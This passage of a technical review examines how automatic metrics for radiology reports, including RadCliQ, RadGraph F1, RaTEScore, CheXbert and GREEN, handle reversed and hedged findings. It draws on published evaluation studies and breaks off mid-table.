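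The reference report isn't available when a model generates a report for a new X-ray, so a small verifier, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, was trained to predict the RadNLI labels without it. The verifier's input includes the reason for the scan, the imaging technique, any comparison studies and the report's earlier sentences, but not the image. On a test set with roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect sentences, it matched the RadNLI label 75.2% of the time. ReXTrust, an earlier method that uses the generator's internal activations, reached 73.5%, and the confidence intervals overlap.

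Without the image, the verifier can only learn which sentences tend to be right in a given context. That may explain why its F1 was 0.865 on sentences that mention pneumothorax, which radiologists usually report as absent, and 0.664 on sentences that mention consolidation. The verifier may be least useful for unusual findings that only the image can confirm.

The verifier helped a little as a filter. Discarding the 10% of reports with the lowest average score raised the CheXbert F1 of the rest from 0.329 to 0.344. Thomas and colleagues also had MAIRA-2 write 128 reports for each study and used the verifier to choose one. Picking the report with the highest average score gave an F1 of 0.308. Grouping the reports with identical CheXbert labels, adding up the scores in each group and picking the best report from the group with the highest total raised it to 0.357. Most of that improvement comes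 from effectively voting on the labels, which also determine the F1, so the experiment is weak evidence that entailment judgments pick out more accurate reports.

Thomas and colleagues leave it to future work to use the verifier as a training reward. Their labels would first need a counterpart for omissions, because a reward based only on whether each generated sentence is entailed favours short, cautious reports. The fact_ENTNLI reward at least includes recall.

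Other filters compare a model's reports with each other. In *RadFlag* (2024), GPT-4 judges whether each finding is entailed, partially entailed or not entailed by other reports sampled from the generator. Findings that few of those reports support are suspect. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) also measures agreement among sampled reports, and its estimates stopped improving at about seven samples. Rejecting the most uncertain reports reduced references to nonexistent earlier scans. Such filters don't need a radiologist's report, but they miss errors that the generator makes every time.

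### Later rewards based on support

Some newer rewards keep the structure of fact_ENTNLI but replace its parts with large language models. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) uses this approach for notes on conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o splits each note into claims, and the reward is the F1 between the generated claims and those in a reference. Claims are a better unit than entities because a single claim can hold all of "no pleural effusion", including the negation. For chest X-rays, a reward can also test single facts against the reference's disease labels. This removes the search for a matching sentence but again limits the reward to a fixed list of diseases.

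*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) applies a support test to report checking. One model writes a record of which of 12 findings an X-ray shows, and a second model uses only that record to judge whether a sentence from a report is supported or unsupported, with no neutral option. A program marks any findings missing from the record as absent before the second model sees it.

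Filling the gaps in this way treats unmentioned findings as absent. If the record doesn't mention pneumothorax, the judge should reject "There is a pneumothorax" and accept "No pneumothorax", whereas an NLI model would label both sentences neutral. The writer can thus earn credit for findings it never assessed. Hedged findings are a worse problem, because the program accepts only true or false as a finding's status and drops entries with any other value. If an entry marked pneumonia as "possible", the program would drop it and presumably record pneumonia as absent.

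### Rewards that encourage hedging

Researchers have also tried to train models directly to express uncertainty. *CURV* (2025) introduced a model that first learns to link hedged phrases to regions of the X-ray and then to write out its reasoning. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards format, accuracy (including how the report expresses uncertainty) and coherence (whether the findings, reasoning and conclusion agree). On MIMIC-CXR, the model reached a CheXbert F1 of 57.12 and a RadGraph F1 of 19.54, up from 26.83 and 6.03 before reinforcement learning. These scores suggest better reports overall, but neither measures hedging separately.

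Reinforcement learning may also make report generators overuse hedging words. *UR2-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach of *CURV* with a model that looks at a region of the image again when it is unsure, and added a reward term for how well the text matches the region. "Appears" occurred 2.03 times per thousand words in radiologists' reports, 4.34 times in the model's reports after supervised training, and 8.11 times after reinforcement learning. The corresponding rates for "suggestive of" were 0.49, 2.17 and 4.74.

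Chen and colleagues note that the overuse began before reinforcement learning, which then amplified it. It probably came from their training data. A language model had rewritten sentences in the reasoning examples to include a hedge from a short list that contains both phrases. If the counts include the report generator's reasoning as well as its final reports, they overstate how often a doctor would see the phrases.

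Training can remove hedges, as it did for Delbrouck and colleagues' RadGraph-trained model, or add them, as it did for Chen and colleagues' model, which nearly doubled its use of "appears". The number of hedges is weak evidence of whether they are attached to the right findings. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well calibrated their model's expressed uncertainty was on 50 test cases. The average rose only slightly, from 2.38 out of 5 before reinforcement learning to 2.56 after it, and the sample was small.

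## RadCliQ: predicting radiologists' error counts from other metrics

Metrics that count words, match entities or compare disease labels make different mistakes, so a combination might agree with radiologists better than any one of them. Yu and colleagues, who collected ReXVal, built such a combination, called RadCliQ (Radiology Report Clinical Quality). It uses regression to predict how many errors radiologists would count in a candidate report, based on the report's scores on existing metrics. A lower score is therefore better, unlike with BLEU or RadGraph F1.

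RadCliQ has more than one version, and scores from different versions are not interchangeable. A 2022 preprint describes a version with two inputs and gives its coefficients. The journal article that followed in *Patterns* in 2023 describes a version with four inputs, which exists as v0 and v1.

### The 2022 formula

For the preprint, the researchers used four metrics to compare five report generators with a baseline that returned random reports from the training data. All five generators scored above the baseline on BLEU and RadGraph F1, but not all did on BERTScore or CheXbert vector similarity. The researchers therefore built the composite from BLEU and RadGraph F1, even though BERTScore had agreed best with the radiologists on ReXVal.

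They standardized both scores, so that a value $z$ of 1 means one standard deviation above the average for ReXVal's 200 pairs. They then fitted a linear regression to the radiologists' total error counts, significant and insignificant errors together:

$$\text{predicted errors} = 1.642 - 0.559\,z_{\text{BLEU}} - 0.526\,z_{\text{RadGraph}}$$

RadCliQ predicts 1.642 errors for a pair of reports with average scores. The prediction falls by 0.559 when BLEU rises by one standard deviation and by 0.526 when RadGraph F1 does, so the two inputs have nearly equal weight.

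The formula explains 42% of the variation in the error counts (R² = 0.423). Its Kendall's tau with the counts is 0.522, compared with 0.500 for BERTScore, 0.463 for RadGraph F1, 0.459 for BLEU and 0.457 for CheXbert similarity. The researchers tested the formula on the same 200 pairs they had used to fit it, but this probably inflated the result only a little because the formula has just three fitted numbers.

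More importantly, the composite's lead over BERTScore is only 0.022, which could easily be chance. The preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.520 to 0.525 for the composite's tau, which is implausibly narrow for 200 pairs. On the same pairs, *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports an interval of 0.39 to 0.55 for RadGraph F1.

The predicted number of errors can also be negative, unlike a true count. A candidate two standard deviations above average on both inputs gets −0.53 errors. The prediction has a maximum too, because neither BLEU nor RadGraph F1 can fall below zero. A correct report in unfamiliar wording and a report full of false findings can both come close to that maximum.

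This may be one reason why the five generators scored so similarly to the random reports. The best of them, M2 Trans from Miura and colleagues, had a predicted error count only 5.5% below the baseline's. Its reports had an average BLEU of 0.087, while reports retrieved for their high BLEU averaged 0.566. So the formula was applied to reports very unlike many of those it was fitted to, although the generators may also have been poor.

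### How the formula treats a reversed finding

Neither version of RadCliQ has an input specifically for negation or hedging. In the 2022 formula, negation affects the prediction mainly through RadGraph F1, since BLEU treats "no" like any other word.

Suppose one candidate copies most of the reference but reverses a finding, which puts its BLEU one standard deviation above average and its RadGraph F1 one below. A second candidate paraphrases the reference correctly, with BLEU one standard deviation below average and an average RadGraph F1. These values are only illustrative, but the formula then gives

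$$\text{reversed finding: } 1.642 - 0.559 + 0.526 = 1.609$$

$$\text{correct paraphrase: } 1.642 + 0.559 - 0 = 2.201$$

RadCliQ predicts about 0.6 fewer errors for the incorrect near-copy than for the correct paraphrase. With a gap of two standard deviations in BLEU, the paraphrase would rank better only if its RadGraph F1 were more than 2.13 standard deviations higher than the near-copy's. That lead would be hard to reach because RadGraph F1 also penalizes synonyms, and in a longer report the reversal would barely lower the near-copy's score. If the near-copy were one standard deviation above average on both inputs, RadCliQ would predict only 0.56 errors for it.

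The next table shows the same problem with actual sentences, using the reference "There is no left pleural effusion" and assuming that RadGraph extracts the entities correctly.

| Candidate | BLEU-2 | RadGraph F1 | Predicted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no left pleural fluid | 0.82 | 0.58 | fewest |
| There is a left pleural effusion | 0.71 | 0.58 | second fewest, tied |
| There is no right pleural effusion | 0.71 | 0.58 | second fewest, tied |
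| There is a possible left pleural effusion | 0.60 | 0.58 | second most |
| No fluid in the left pleural space | 0.27 | 0.29 | most |

The candidate that asserts the effusion and the one that names the wrong side have identical scores on both inputs, so the formula predicts the same number of errors for each. It predicts more errors for the hedged candidate than for the flat assertion, although the hedge is arguably closer to the radiologist's denial, because the extra word "possible" lowers BLEU while RadGraph F1 stays the same. It predicts the most errors for the correct paraphrase in the last row.

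Refitting RadCliQ's weights on more reports could change how much each input metric counts, but candidate reports with the same scores on every input would still get the same RadCliQ score.

### The published versions

The review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* explains that the *Patterns* version of RadCliQ adds BERTScore and CheXbert similarity to BLEU and RadGraph F1. In Zhao and colleagues' polarity test, which set synonyms against opposites, CheXbert similarity was among the best metrics and BERTScore was among the worst.

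Researchers use both v0 and v1. On 15 May 2023, the laboratory's code account, rajpurkarlab (2023), released software that computes v1. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) calls v0 the version in common use, and *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* still tested both in November 2026. RadCliQ is also one of eight metrics on *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard for report generators. Xu and colleagues note that composite scores such as RadCliQ are hard to replicate, partly because they depend on how each input is implemented.

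The published version has a better test than the preprint because Yu and colleagues kept 40 of the 200 pairs out of the fitting. In *FineRadScore*, Huang, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) repeat the results for these pairs but do not say which version of RadCliQ the results are from.

| Metric | Kendall's tau on 40 held-out pairs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.414 | 0.156 to 0.635 |
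| BERTScore | 0.505 | 0.273 to 0.671 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.528 | 0.357 to 0.687 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.537 | 0.330 to 0.717 |
| RadCliQ | 0.615 | 0.450 to 0.749 |

The main evidence for the composite is that it agreed with the radiologists better than any of its inputs did on pairs not used to fit it. Combining the metrics plausibly helps, since each misses errors that another may catch. But the intervals overlap heavily, and 40 pairs are too few to establish a lead of 0.078 over CheXbert similarity. Agreement is also much weaker in Xu and colleagues' newer data.

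RadCliQ also runs fairly fast. In a speed test on the RadEval project page, Xu and colleagues measured about 161 milliseconds per report for RadCliQ and about 2,200 milliseconds for GREEN, which uses a language model with seven billion parameters.

In a test described on the same page, "No pleural effusion" is changed to "Pleural effusion". BERTScore is still 0.893, RadGraph F1 falls from 1.0 to 0.50, and RadCliQ-v1 rises by about 1.7. RadCliQ-v1 clearly responds to this reversal, but a one-finding report is the easiest case. The rise should be much smaller in a longer report, as with the other metrics.

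Harmless rewording can also raise a report's RadCliQ score. Huang and colleagues scored reports that a model had written for MIMIC-CXR images against versions that radiologists had corrected with as few changes as possible. The average RadCliQ was 0.01. When Claude 3 Opus corrected the model's reports, the average fell to −1.25, so the errors Claude removed had been adding about 1.26 to the score. GPT-4 then paraphrased a subset of the original reports, and radiologists checked that the meaning had not changed. The paraphrases averaged 0.98.

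Paraphrasing therefore raised RadCliQ by about 0.97, roughly three quarters as much as the errors did. The comparison is approximate because the paraphrased reports are a subset whose original average could have differed from 0.01. Still, it suggests that the published version, like the 2022 formula, can rank a reworded report below one with a real error.

### What the error counts teach the formula

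RadCliQ's regression was trained on ReXVal, whose candidate reports are all close matches to their references, so it had few examples of reports that differed greatly from the reference. ReXVal's reports also contain only the impression, the short summary at the end of a radiology report. The most common impression in the retrieval pool was "No acute cardiopulmonary process".

Short impressions like this probably make agreement with radiologists look easier than it is. A stock sentence often has an exact copy among the thousands of available reports. Every metric gives the copy a perfect score and the radiologists count no errors, which would help explain why zero counts are common among ReXVal's shortest reports. Such pairs raise the correlation for any metric, including one that ignores polarity.

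The target also counts all errors equally. The total rises by one whether the candidate reports a pneumothorax that the radiologist ruled out or mentions a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference leaves out. Ostmeier and colleagues object that total counts ignore clinical significance and that new metrics may overfit to this benchmark. They also find RadCliQ hard to interpret because its weights are unknown, although the preprint gives the weights for its own version.

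The 2022 formula gives BLEU slightly more weight than RadGraph F1 because the regression was fitted to all errors together, which can hide a metric's weakness on one type of error. Reports retrieved for their high BLEU contained an average of 0.807 false predictions of findings, nearly twice the 0.427 in reports retrieved for their high RadGraph F1. False predictions include findings that the reference denies but the candidate asserts, so BLEU is a poor guide to this kind of error.

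A metric could agree closely with the total error counts while ignoring polarity. Suppose reversals account for a tenth of the variance in the counts and are unrelated to the other errors. A metric that tracked every other error perfectly but missed every reversal would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95, with the totals. The 2022 formula's correlation is $\sqrt{0.423}$, or 0.65. Better agreement with radiologists is a good reason to prefer RadCliQ for ranking reports overall, but it doesn't show that RadCliQ detects reversals.

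The evidence on hedges is even weaker. ReXVal has no error category for them, so the regression had little data on how heavily to penalize a dropped or added hedge.

### The same metric in six hospitals

In *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) tested both published versions of RadCliQ on reports from outside MIMIC-CXR. They took 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals, in Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United States. The 240 reports differed widely in style. For example, those from Taiwan used many abbreviations, and those from Germany were machine translations.

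The test had three steps:

1. GPT-4 rewrote each original report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, with instructions that kept the content. A clinical expert checked 10 of the rewrites.
2. GPT-4 changed a few lines of the rewritten report to introduce errors and left the rest alone. The result was the candidate.
3. Each metric scored the candidate twice, once against the original report and once against the rewritten one.

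The suggested errors included stating that a present condition was absent or that an excluded condition was present, and changing a condition's location, size or severity. Many of the errors are therefore probably polarity flips. The suggestions did not include adding or removing hedges.

The candidate's errors are the same in both comparisons, so an ideal metric would give it the same score twice. Both versions of RadCliQ gave significantly worse scores against the original wording at all six hospitals. The average t-statistic, which measures how large and consistent the difference was, was −20.5 for v0 and −22.2 for v1, compared with −29.7 for BERTScore, −27.2 for BLEU, −13.7 for RadGraph F1 and −6.3 for CheXbert similarity. RadCliQ evidently inherits much of the style sensitivity of BERTScore and BLEU, its two general-purpose inputs.

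An internal medicine physician and a radiology resident then counted the errors, each reviewing a different half of the candidates. The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between RadCliQ and their counts. A value of 1 would mean that ranking a hospital's reports by RadCliQ gives the same order as ranking them by error count.

| Hospital | v0, original reference | v1, original reference | v0, rewritten reference | v1, rewritten reference |
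|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Germany | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Lebanon | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Taiwan | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| United States | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

With 40 reports per hospital, a correlation must exceed about 0.31 to be distinguishable from zero, and only one of these correlations does. Against the original reports, the six correlations average 0.03 for v0 and −0.02 for v1. Matching the style raises the averages only to 0.11 and 0.07. v1, the newer version, did slightly worse than v0 in all 12 comparisons.

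RadCliQ did not beat all of its inputs here either. CheXbert similarity alone averaged 0.12 against the original reports and 0.15 against the rewritten ones, slightly better than both versions of RadCliQ.

The contrast with ReXVal may come partly from report length. In ReXVal, long reports tend to have more errors and are also hard to match by retrieval, so high error counts go with low scores. In this test, GPT-4 changed a few lines and copied the rest. A long report can therefore contain more errors and still share more of its text with the reference, which would weaken or reverse the correlation. BLEU's correlations were negative at every hospital in both comparisons, as expected if report length has this effect.

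FineRadScore, which has GPT-4 identify the lines that need correcting, had average correlations with the reviewers' counts of about 0.5 when it used the original references and 0.65 when it used the rewritten ones. It had some advantages, since GPT-4 also wrote the candidates and the metric counts faulty lines much as the reviewers counted errors. But its results show that the reviewers' counts were not just noise, and that an automatic metric could have ranked these reports much better than RadCliQ did.

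Banerjee and colleagues do not separate reversals from other errors, so their test can't show how RadCliQ responds to reversals alone. But most of the wording in the test is intact and a few changes alter the meaning, which is when reversals are hardest to catch. RadCliQ's agreement with radiologists on ReXVal did not hold under those conditions.

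## Tests with rewritten reports: which metrics notice a reversed or hedged finding

Banerjee and colleagues' test of RadCliQ mixed reversed findings with other errors, as radiologists' error counts do. *ReEvalMed*, by Li and colleagues, tests each type of error separately, with negation and uncertainty as separate categories. It uses rewritten reports that each differ from the original in one respect, either seriously or harmlessly. A good metric should give reports with serious changes lower scores than those with harmless ones. The test covers RadGraph F1, RaTEScore, AlignScore and CheXbert label matching.

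### How the pairs were made

Li and colleagues took 50 random reports from MIMIC-CXR and 20 from ReXVal that radiologists had picked for being rich in information. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrote them, each time changing one of 12 aspects through an inaccuracy, an omission or a fabrication. Clinicians reviewed all 400 pairs of original and rewritten reports. Location, severity, description and comparison with earlier scans each have 30 pairs with a serious change and 30 with a harmless one. The other eight aspects, including negation and uncertainty, have ten of each.

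In one serious negation pair, "no pneumothoraces" becomes "right pneumothorax", which could lead doctors to place an unnecessary chest tube. In a harmless negation pair, the rewrite omits a remark about food in the esophagus. A serious uncertainty pair changes "may represent atelectasis or pneumonia" to "represents atelectasis", so a doctor might withhold antibiotics. A harmless uncertainty pair replaces "may be" with "appears to be".

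The categories overlap. The ten serious negation pairs are spread evenly over the three types of error, so some of them probably omit a denial instead of reversing it. The atelectasis example removes a hedge but also drops pneumonia as a possibility. One of the serious changes filed under typing and grammar errors reverses the meaning by changing "most likely due to low lung volumes and positioning" to "unlikely the cause".

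### The scores

The table gives average scores out of 100. GREEN, the language-model judge, is there for comparison.

| Metric | Negation, serious | Negation, harmless | Uncertainty, serious | Uncertainty, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaTEScore | 91.7 | 64.6 | 92.7 | 88.6 |
| AlignScore | 79.2 | 61.1 | 72.5 | 80.5 |
| RadGraph F1 | 89.2 | 39.1 | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| CheXbert | 69.2 | 83.8 | 60.3 | 89.7 |
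| GREEN | 80.6 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 77.5 |
| BERTScore | 97.7 | 88.9 | 97.7 | 94.2 |
| BLEU | 83.0 | 24.9 | 75.5 | 45.5 |

Only CheXbert and GREEN score serious changes to negation lower than harmless ones, and GREEN's gap is two points. For changes to uncertainty, only CheXbert and AlignScore do so. RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore both record whether a finding is present or absent, yet they score the serious negation changes higher than the harmless ones, by 50 and 27 points respectively.

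Each figure is an average of about ten pairs. Li and colleagues chose not to run significance tests and don't report how much scores vary within a category. If individual pairs typically fall 20 points above or below the average, two averages of ten have to differ by about 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. By that rough standard, chance probably doesn't explain the negation results for RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore or CheXbert's result on uncertainty, but it could explain CheXbert's 15-point gap on negation and AlignScore's 8-point gap on uncertainty.

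CheXbert does well here partly because Li and colleagues compared all four statuses, so changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" counts as an error. Some studies still reduce the statuses to yes or no. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, for example, counts uncertain labels as not present.

CheXbert also averages over few items. If a report mentions three of the 14 listed conditions and one changes status, two of the three still match and the score drops to 67. If all 14 labels counted, including those for conditions neither report mentions, the same change would lower the score only to 93. The measured averages of 69.2 and 60.3 suggest that unmentioned conditions do not count as matches, though a few pairs with very low scores could also explain these averages.

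CheXbert's short list of labels also makes it miss other serious changes. It averaged 99.9 on serious inaccuracies of location, such as moving a rib fracture from left to right. The list also explains some of its good results on harmless changes, since no label covers food in the esophagus. Over all 400 pairs, CheXbert averaged 87.7 on serious changes and 90.4 on harmless ones, and GREEN averaged 74.3 and 74.8. They are the only two of the nine metrics that scored serious changes lower than harmless ones overall, and for each metric the two confidence intervals overlap.

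Li and colleagues did not test fact_ENTNLI or RadCliQ. RadCliQ returns a single number, the total number of errors it predicts, so they could have compared its scores for serious and harmless changes. They left it out because, they said, it returns error counts by category and not a single score.

### Why the order comes out backwards

The serious and harmless pairs differ in how much surrounding text they include, as well as in how serious the change is. In the serious pairs, Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding report so that the error would be the main difference. In the harmless pairs, they cut the surrounding text, sometimes down to the changed part alone, so that metrics could not give a high score just because the rest matched. The comparison is therefore partly between long texts with a small change and short texts with a large one.

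RaTEScore's formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose all entities have equal weight, a reversal keeps the entity's name but incurs the 0.36 penalty factor, and a harmless rewording lowers name similarity to 0.85.

| Text scored | Harmless rewording | Reversed finding |
|---|---|---|
| The changed finding alone | 0.850 | 0.360 |
| The changed finding and nine unchanged ones | 0.985 | 0.936 |

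In each row, the reversal scores lower than the harmless rewording, as it should. But the ReEvalMed design is closer to comparing the rewording in the first row with the reversal in the second, and there the reversal scores higher, 0.936 to 0.850. A reversal scores higher than the isolated rewording once its text has five entities. One reversal among about eight entities would produce RaTEScore's measured average of 91.7 on serious negation changes.

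BLEU gives a rough measure of the imbalance because it compares wording, not meaning. Its average is 58 points higher on the serious negation pairs than on the harmless ones, but only 30 points higher for uncertainty, evidently because the harmless uncertainty pairs kept more of their wording. RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore also wrongly score the serious pairs higher, and their gaps are smaller for uncertainty too. The gap falls from 50 points to 3 for RadGraph F1 and from 27 to 4 for RaTEScore, while AlignScore ranks the uncertainty pairs correctly but not the negation pairs. So the table is poor evidence that RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore handle negation worse than uncertainty.

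Li and colleagues attribute RaTEScore's result to the metric relying too much on surface matching of entities. That may be part of the reason, but their data cannot separate it from the effect of the missing context.

The test's design does not fully explain RadGraph F1's low average of 39.1 on the harmless negation changes, since a metric that recognized synonyms would have scored them high even on short texts. The low average is consistent with RadGraph F1's exact matching, which treats "fluid" and "effusion" as different findings. AlignScore scored 61.1 on the same pairs, which suggests that a model without radiology training often fails to recognize a faithful rewording. However, some of those pairs add a trivial statement that the reference does not support, and AlignScore is designed to penalize such additions.

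AlignScore's results by type of error also confirm a weakness in its formula, which can miss omissions because it checks whether the reference supports the candidate but not the reverse. In the four aspects with separate figures for omissions, it scored serious omissions at 89 to 97 and inaccuracies at 51 to 71.

Comparing serious changes only with each other removes most of the imbalance, since all of them kept their context.

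| Metric | Negation | Uncertainty | All serious changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaTEScore | 91.7 | 92.7 | 89.2 |
| AlignScore | 79.2 | 72.5 | 71.5 |
| RadGraph F1 | 89.2 | 86.3 | 81.4 |
| CheXbert | 69.2 | 60.3 | 87.7 |
| GREEN | 80.6 | 83.8 | 74.3 |

Every metric here except CheXbert penalizes negation and uncertainty errors less than the average serious error. That average includes changes to style, terminology and grammar, which tend to alter more words. Without those three aspects, the result for negation still holds, but AlignScore no longer penalizes uncertainty errors less than the average, which becomes 73.3. The differences are a few points on ten pairs, so they are only suggestive, but they are in the direction one would expect if metrics respond mainly to how much text has changed.

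A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They rewrote four ReXVal reports at five levels of severity: style changes, trivial factual errors, one serious error, several serious errors, and self-contradiction. One self-contradictory report states that a catheter was removed, then describes the same catheter as badly placed. Every metric's average score should have fallen with each increase in severity, but it rose from trivial errors to one serious error and from several serious errors to self-contradiction. In both cases, the worse reports had fewer altered words.

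### Errors injected into CT reports

*CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) compared altered chest CT reports with the full originals, so missing context was not a problem. A language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, inserted one, two or multiple errors into radiologists' reports, and the study measured how far each metric's score fell from its score for an exact copy. The errors were mainly negations and references to the wrong side of the body, and hedging was not a category.

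| Metric | Fall after one error | After two errors | After multiple errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.089 | 0.165 | 0.397 |
| GREEN | 0.081 | 0.128 | 0.605 |

BERTScore fell by only about 0.02 even with multiple errors, the smallest change of the eight metrics. Sharma and colleagues plot RaTEScore's result but don't give the numbers. They name GREEN and RadGraph F1 as the most affected metrics, so RaTEScore's drop was somewhere between theirs and BERTScore's.

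RadGraph F1 falls more than expected after one error. One reversal should lower the score by about 0.04 in a chest X-ray report of typical length, and by less in a CT report, which is usually longer. The extractor was trained on chest X-ray reports, so it may find few entities in CT reports, which would increase each entity's effect on the score. The language model may also have made changes beyond those requested. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently checked the edits, and they give no separate results for negation and side errors.

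In the test of rewording, the same language model rephrased reports that seven AI generators had written, and each metric scored them against the radiologist's report before and after. RadGraph F1 changed by between −42% and +69%, depending on the generator. These changes are relative to starting scores that may have been low, so they cannot be compared directly with the falls in the table. They do confirm that RadGraph F1 is also sensitive to harmless rewording outside chest X-rays.

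Rewording reports changed the scores of GREEN and CRG, which compares disease labels in CT reports, the least. A metric's scores can be stable simply because it leaves out most of the text. CRG's scores correlated negatively with experts' ratings of 175 reports that the metrics scored differently, while GREEN's correlation was 0.70 and RadGraph F1's was 0.53.

### One reversal at a time

The cleanest evidence on single reversals comes from the experiment in which Yang and colleagues, who developed the RadSEM metric, reversed more and more of a report's findings. They took 2,448 hospital reports on X-ray, CT and MRI scans, translated them into English, split them into single statements, and had GPT-5 assemble five versions of each:

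- **L1:** the same findings in different words
- **L2:** one abnormal finding turned into a normal one
- **L3:** two abnormal findings turned into normal ones
- **L4:** all abnormal findings turned into normal ones
- **L5:** every statement reversed, normal to abnormal and abnormal to normal

All five versions keep the whole report and contain random synonym substitutions. L1 and L2 therefore have the same amount of rewording but differ by one reversal, a comparison that the ReEvalMed pairs do not provide.

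RaTEScore gave L1 the higher score in 70% of reports, where chance would give 50%, and ranked L2 above L3 in 61%. These rates are low because a typical report contains many statements. One of the chest X-ray reports has 21, and if each yields one entity of equal weight, a single reversal lowers RaTEScore by only about 0.03. Using synonyms that match slightly less well across the report could lower the score as much. Reversing everything lowers it much more, and RaTEScore ranked L1 above L5 in 94% of reports.

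Yang and colleagues also counted how often each metric put neighboring levels, or all five levels, in the right order.

| Metric | Neighboring levels in order | All five levels in order | L5 scored above L4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaTEScore | 70.5% | 22.4% | 27% |
| BLEU, single words | 63.4% | 7.7% | 65% |
| METEOR | 59.9% | 5.8% | 60% |
| ROUGE-L | 52.2% | 2.5% | 56% |

The last column shows the clearest benefit of recording polarity. L4 misses every abnormality but still gets the normal findings right, while L5 gets everything wrong. BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L usually score L5 higher. Yang and colleagues explain that reversing the normal findings brings back words for abnormalities, which the reference also contains. RaTEScore scores L5 higher in about a quarter of reports.

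GREEN uses a language model, but it ranked L1 above L2 in only 54% of reports, compared with a 98% success rate on the short texts with synonyms and opposites. Ties count as failures, which probably lowers GREEN's result because it calculates its score from counts of errors and matched findings. Still, a metric that detects a reversal in one sentence may not rank whole reports by it.

GPT-5 wrote the test reports, and RadSEM also runs on GPT-5. This could favor RadSEM but should not affect the ranking of the older metrics. The first four levels only turn abnormal findings into normal ones. The opposite error, asserting a finding the radiologist denied, occurs only in L5, alongside all the other changes. No level changes a hedge. Yang and colleagues did not test RadGraph F1, CheXbert, AlignScore or RadCliQ.

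### What a fair test would hold fixed

Each reference report needs one version with a harmless change and one with a serious change, with the same surrounding text and about the same number of changed words. BLEU provides a simple check on this design. If its scores separate the two versions on average, any metric that responds to wording can do the same, and a correct ranking proves little. Palau and colleagues' spine reports, some of which were duplicated in full, would have failed this check.

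The same edit should be tested in reports with one, five and twenty findings. This would distinguish a metric that cannot detect reversals from one that detects them but hides them by averaging over the other findings. A metric that can't detect reversals needs a better model of language, while one that hides them may only need a different scoring formula.

Tests should reverse both asserted and denied findings, and a hedged version should score between a reworded match and a reversal. If the reference asserts a pleural effusion, a reworded assertion should score highest, "possible pleural effusion" lower, and "no pleural effusion" lowest. If the reference denies the effusion, a reworded denial should score highest, followed by the hedge and then the assertion. As designed, neither RadGraph F1 nor RaTEScore can reliably produce either order.

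A test that hedged findings only with "possible" would show little about how a metric handles other hedges. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) lists 42 phrases that each occur more than ten times with tentative findings in Lunguage, a set of annotated radiology reports. The list leaves out "difficult to assess", which the paper treats as describing a limitation of the image more than doubt about a finding. A test would need a similar rule for choosing phrases.

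Single sentences can test whether a model interprets wording correctly without the added difficulty of long text. Huang and colleagues tested the Jev model on 131 claims they wrote to cover negation, uncertainty and other attributes. Each claim had an expected verdict of supported, contradicted or not addressed by a report. Jev gave the expected verdict on 125. After the researchers corrected three labels and simplified one claim, it was right on 129, including all 22 direct negations and all 16 uncertainty cases. The original score of 125 is safer to rely on because they made these changes after seeing the model's answers.

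One of the two remaining errors was a double negative. Jev labeled "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion" as contradicted by a report of a left effusion. In the other, Jev labeled a claim about a broken femur as contradicted by the phrase "No acute osseous abnormality" in a chest report. For any metric, someone has to decide how much such a broad denial rules out before a candidate can be wrong about it.

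A fair test also needs more than ten pairs per category. The margin of error for the share of correct rankings is about ten percentage points with 100 references and about five with 400. The ReEvalMed pairs could be a starting point if someone restored the missing context to the harmless pairs, but Li and colleagues list the dataset as still under review for release.

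## Scores on real generated reports, and what happens when models train on them

Edited reports show how a metric responds to a deliberately inserted error, but developers mostly use metrics on reports that models wrote from images. These reports mix missed findings, invented findings, routine denials and unfamiliar wording. Radiologists have recently assessed several sets of them, and most metrics' scores match the radiologists' assessments less closely on these sets than on ReXVal.

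### Radiologists who checked the images

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of candidate reports, chosen so that at least one is acceptable at a stated rate. This guarantee is only as reliable as the rule for deciding which reports are acceptable, which is often an automatic metric. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* therefore compares 14 metric variants with radiologists' judgments.

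MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, wrote ten reports for each of 97 MIMIC-CXR studies. Two board-certified radiologists checked the 970 reports against the X-rays rather than against the original reports. For each of 12 kinds of finding, they marked whether it was relevant and whether the report got it right, got it wrong or left it out. A report passed if it got no relevant finding wrong and left none out. 39.4% of the generated reports passed, but 30 of the 97 original reports also failed, which limits how well any metric that relies on them can do.

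The table shows the Spearman correlation, across the 97 studies, between each metric's average score and the share of acceptable reports. The researchers reversed RadCliQ's sign so that higher is better for every metric.

| Metric | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.700 | 0.562 to 0.798 |
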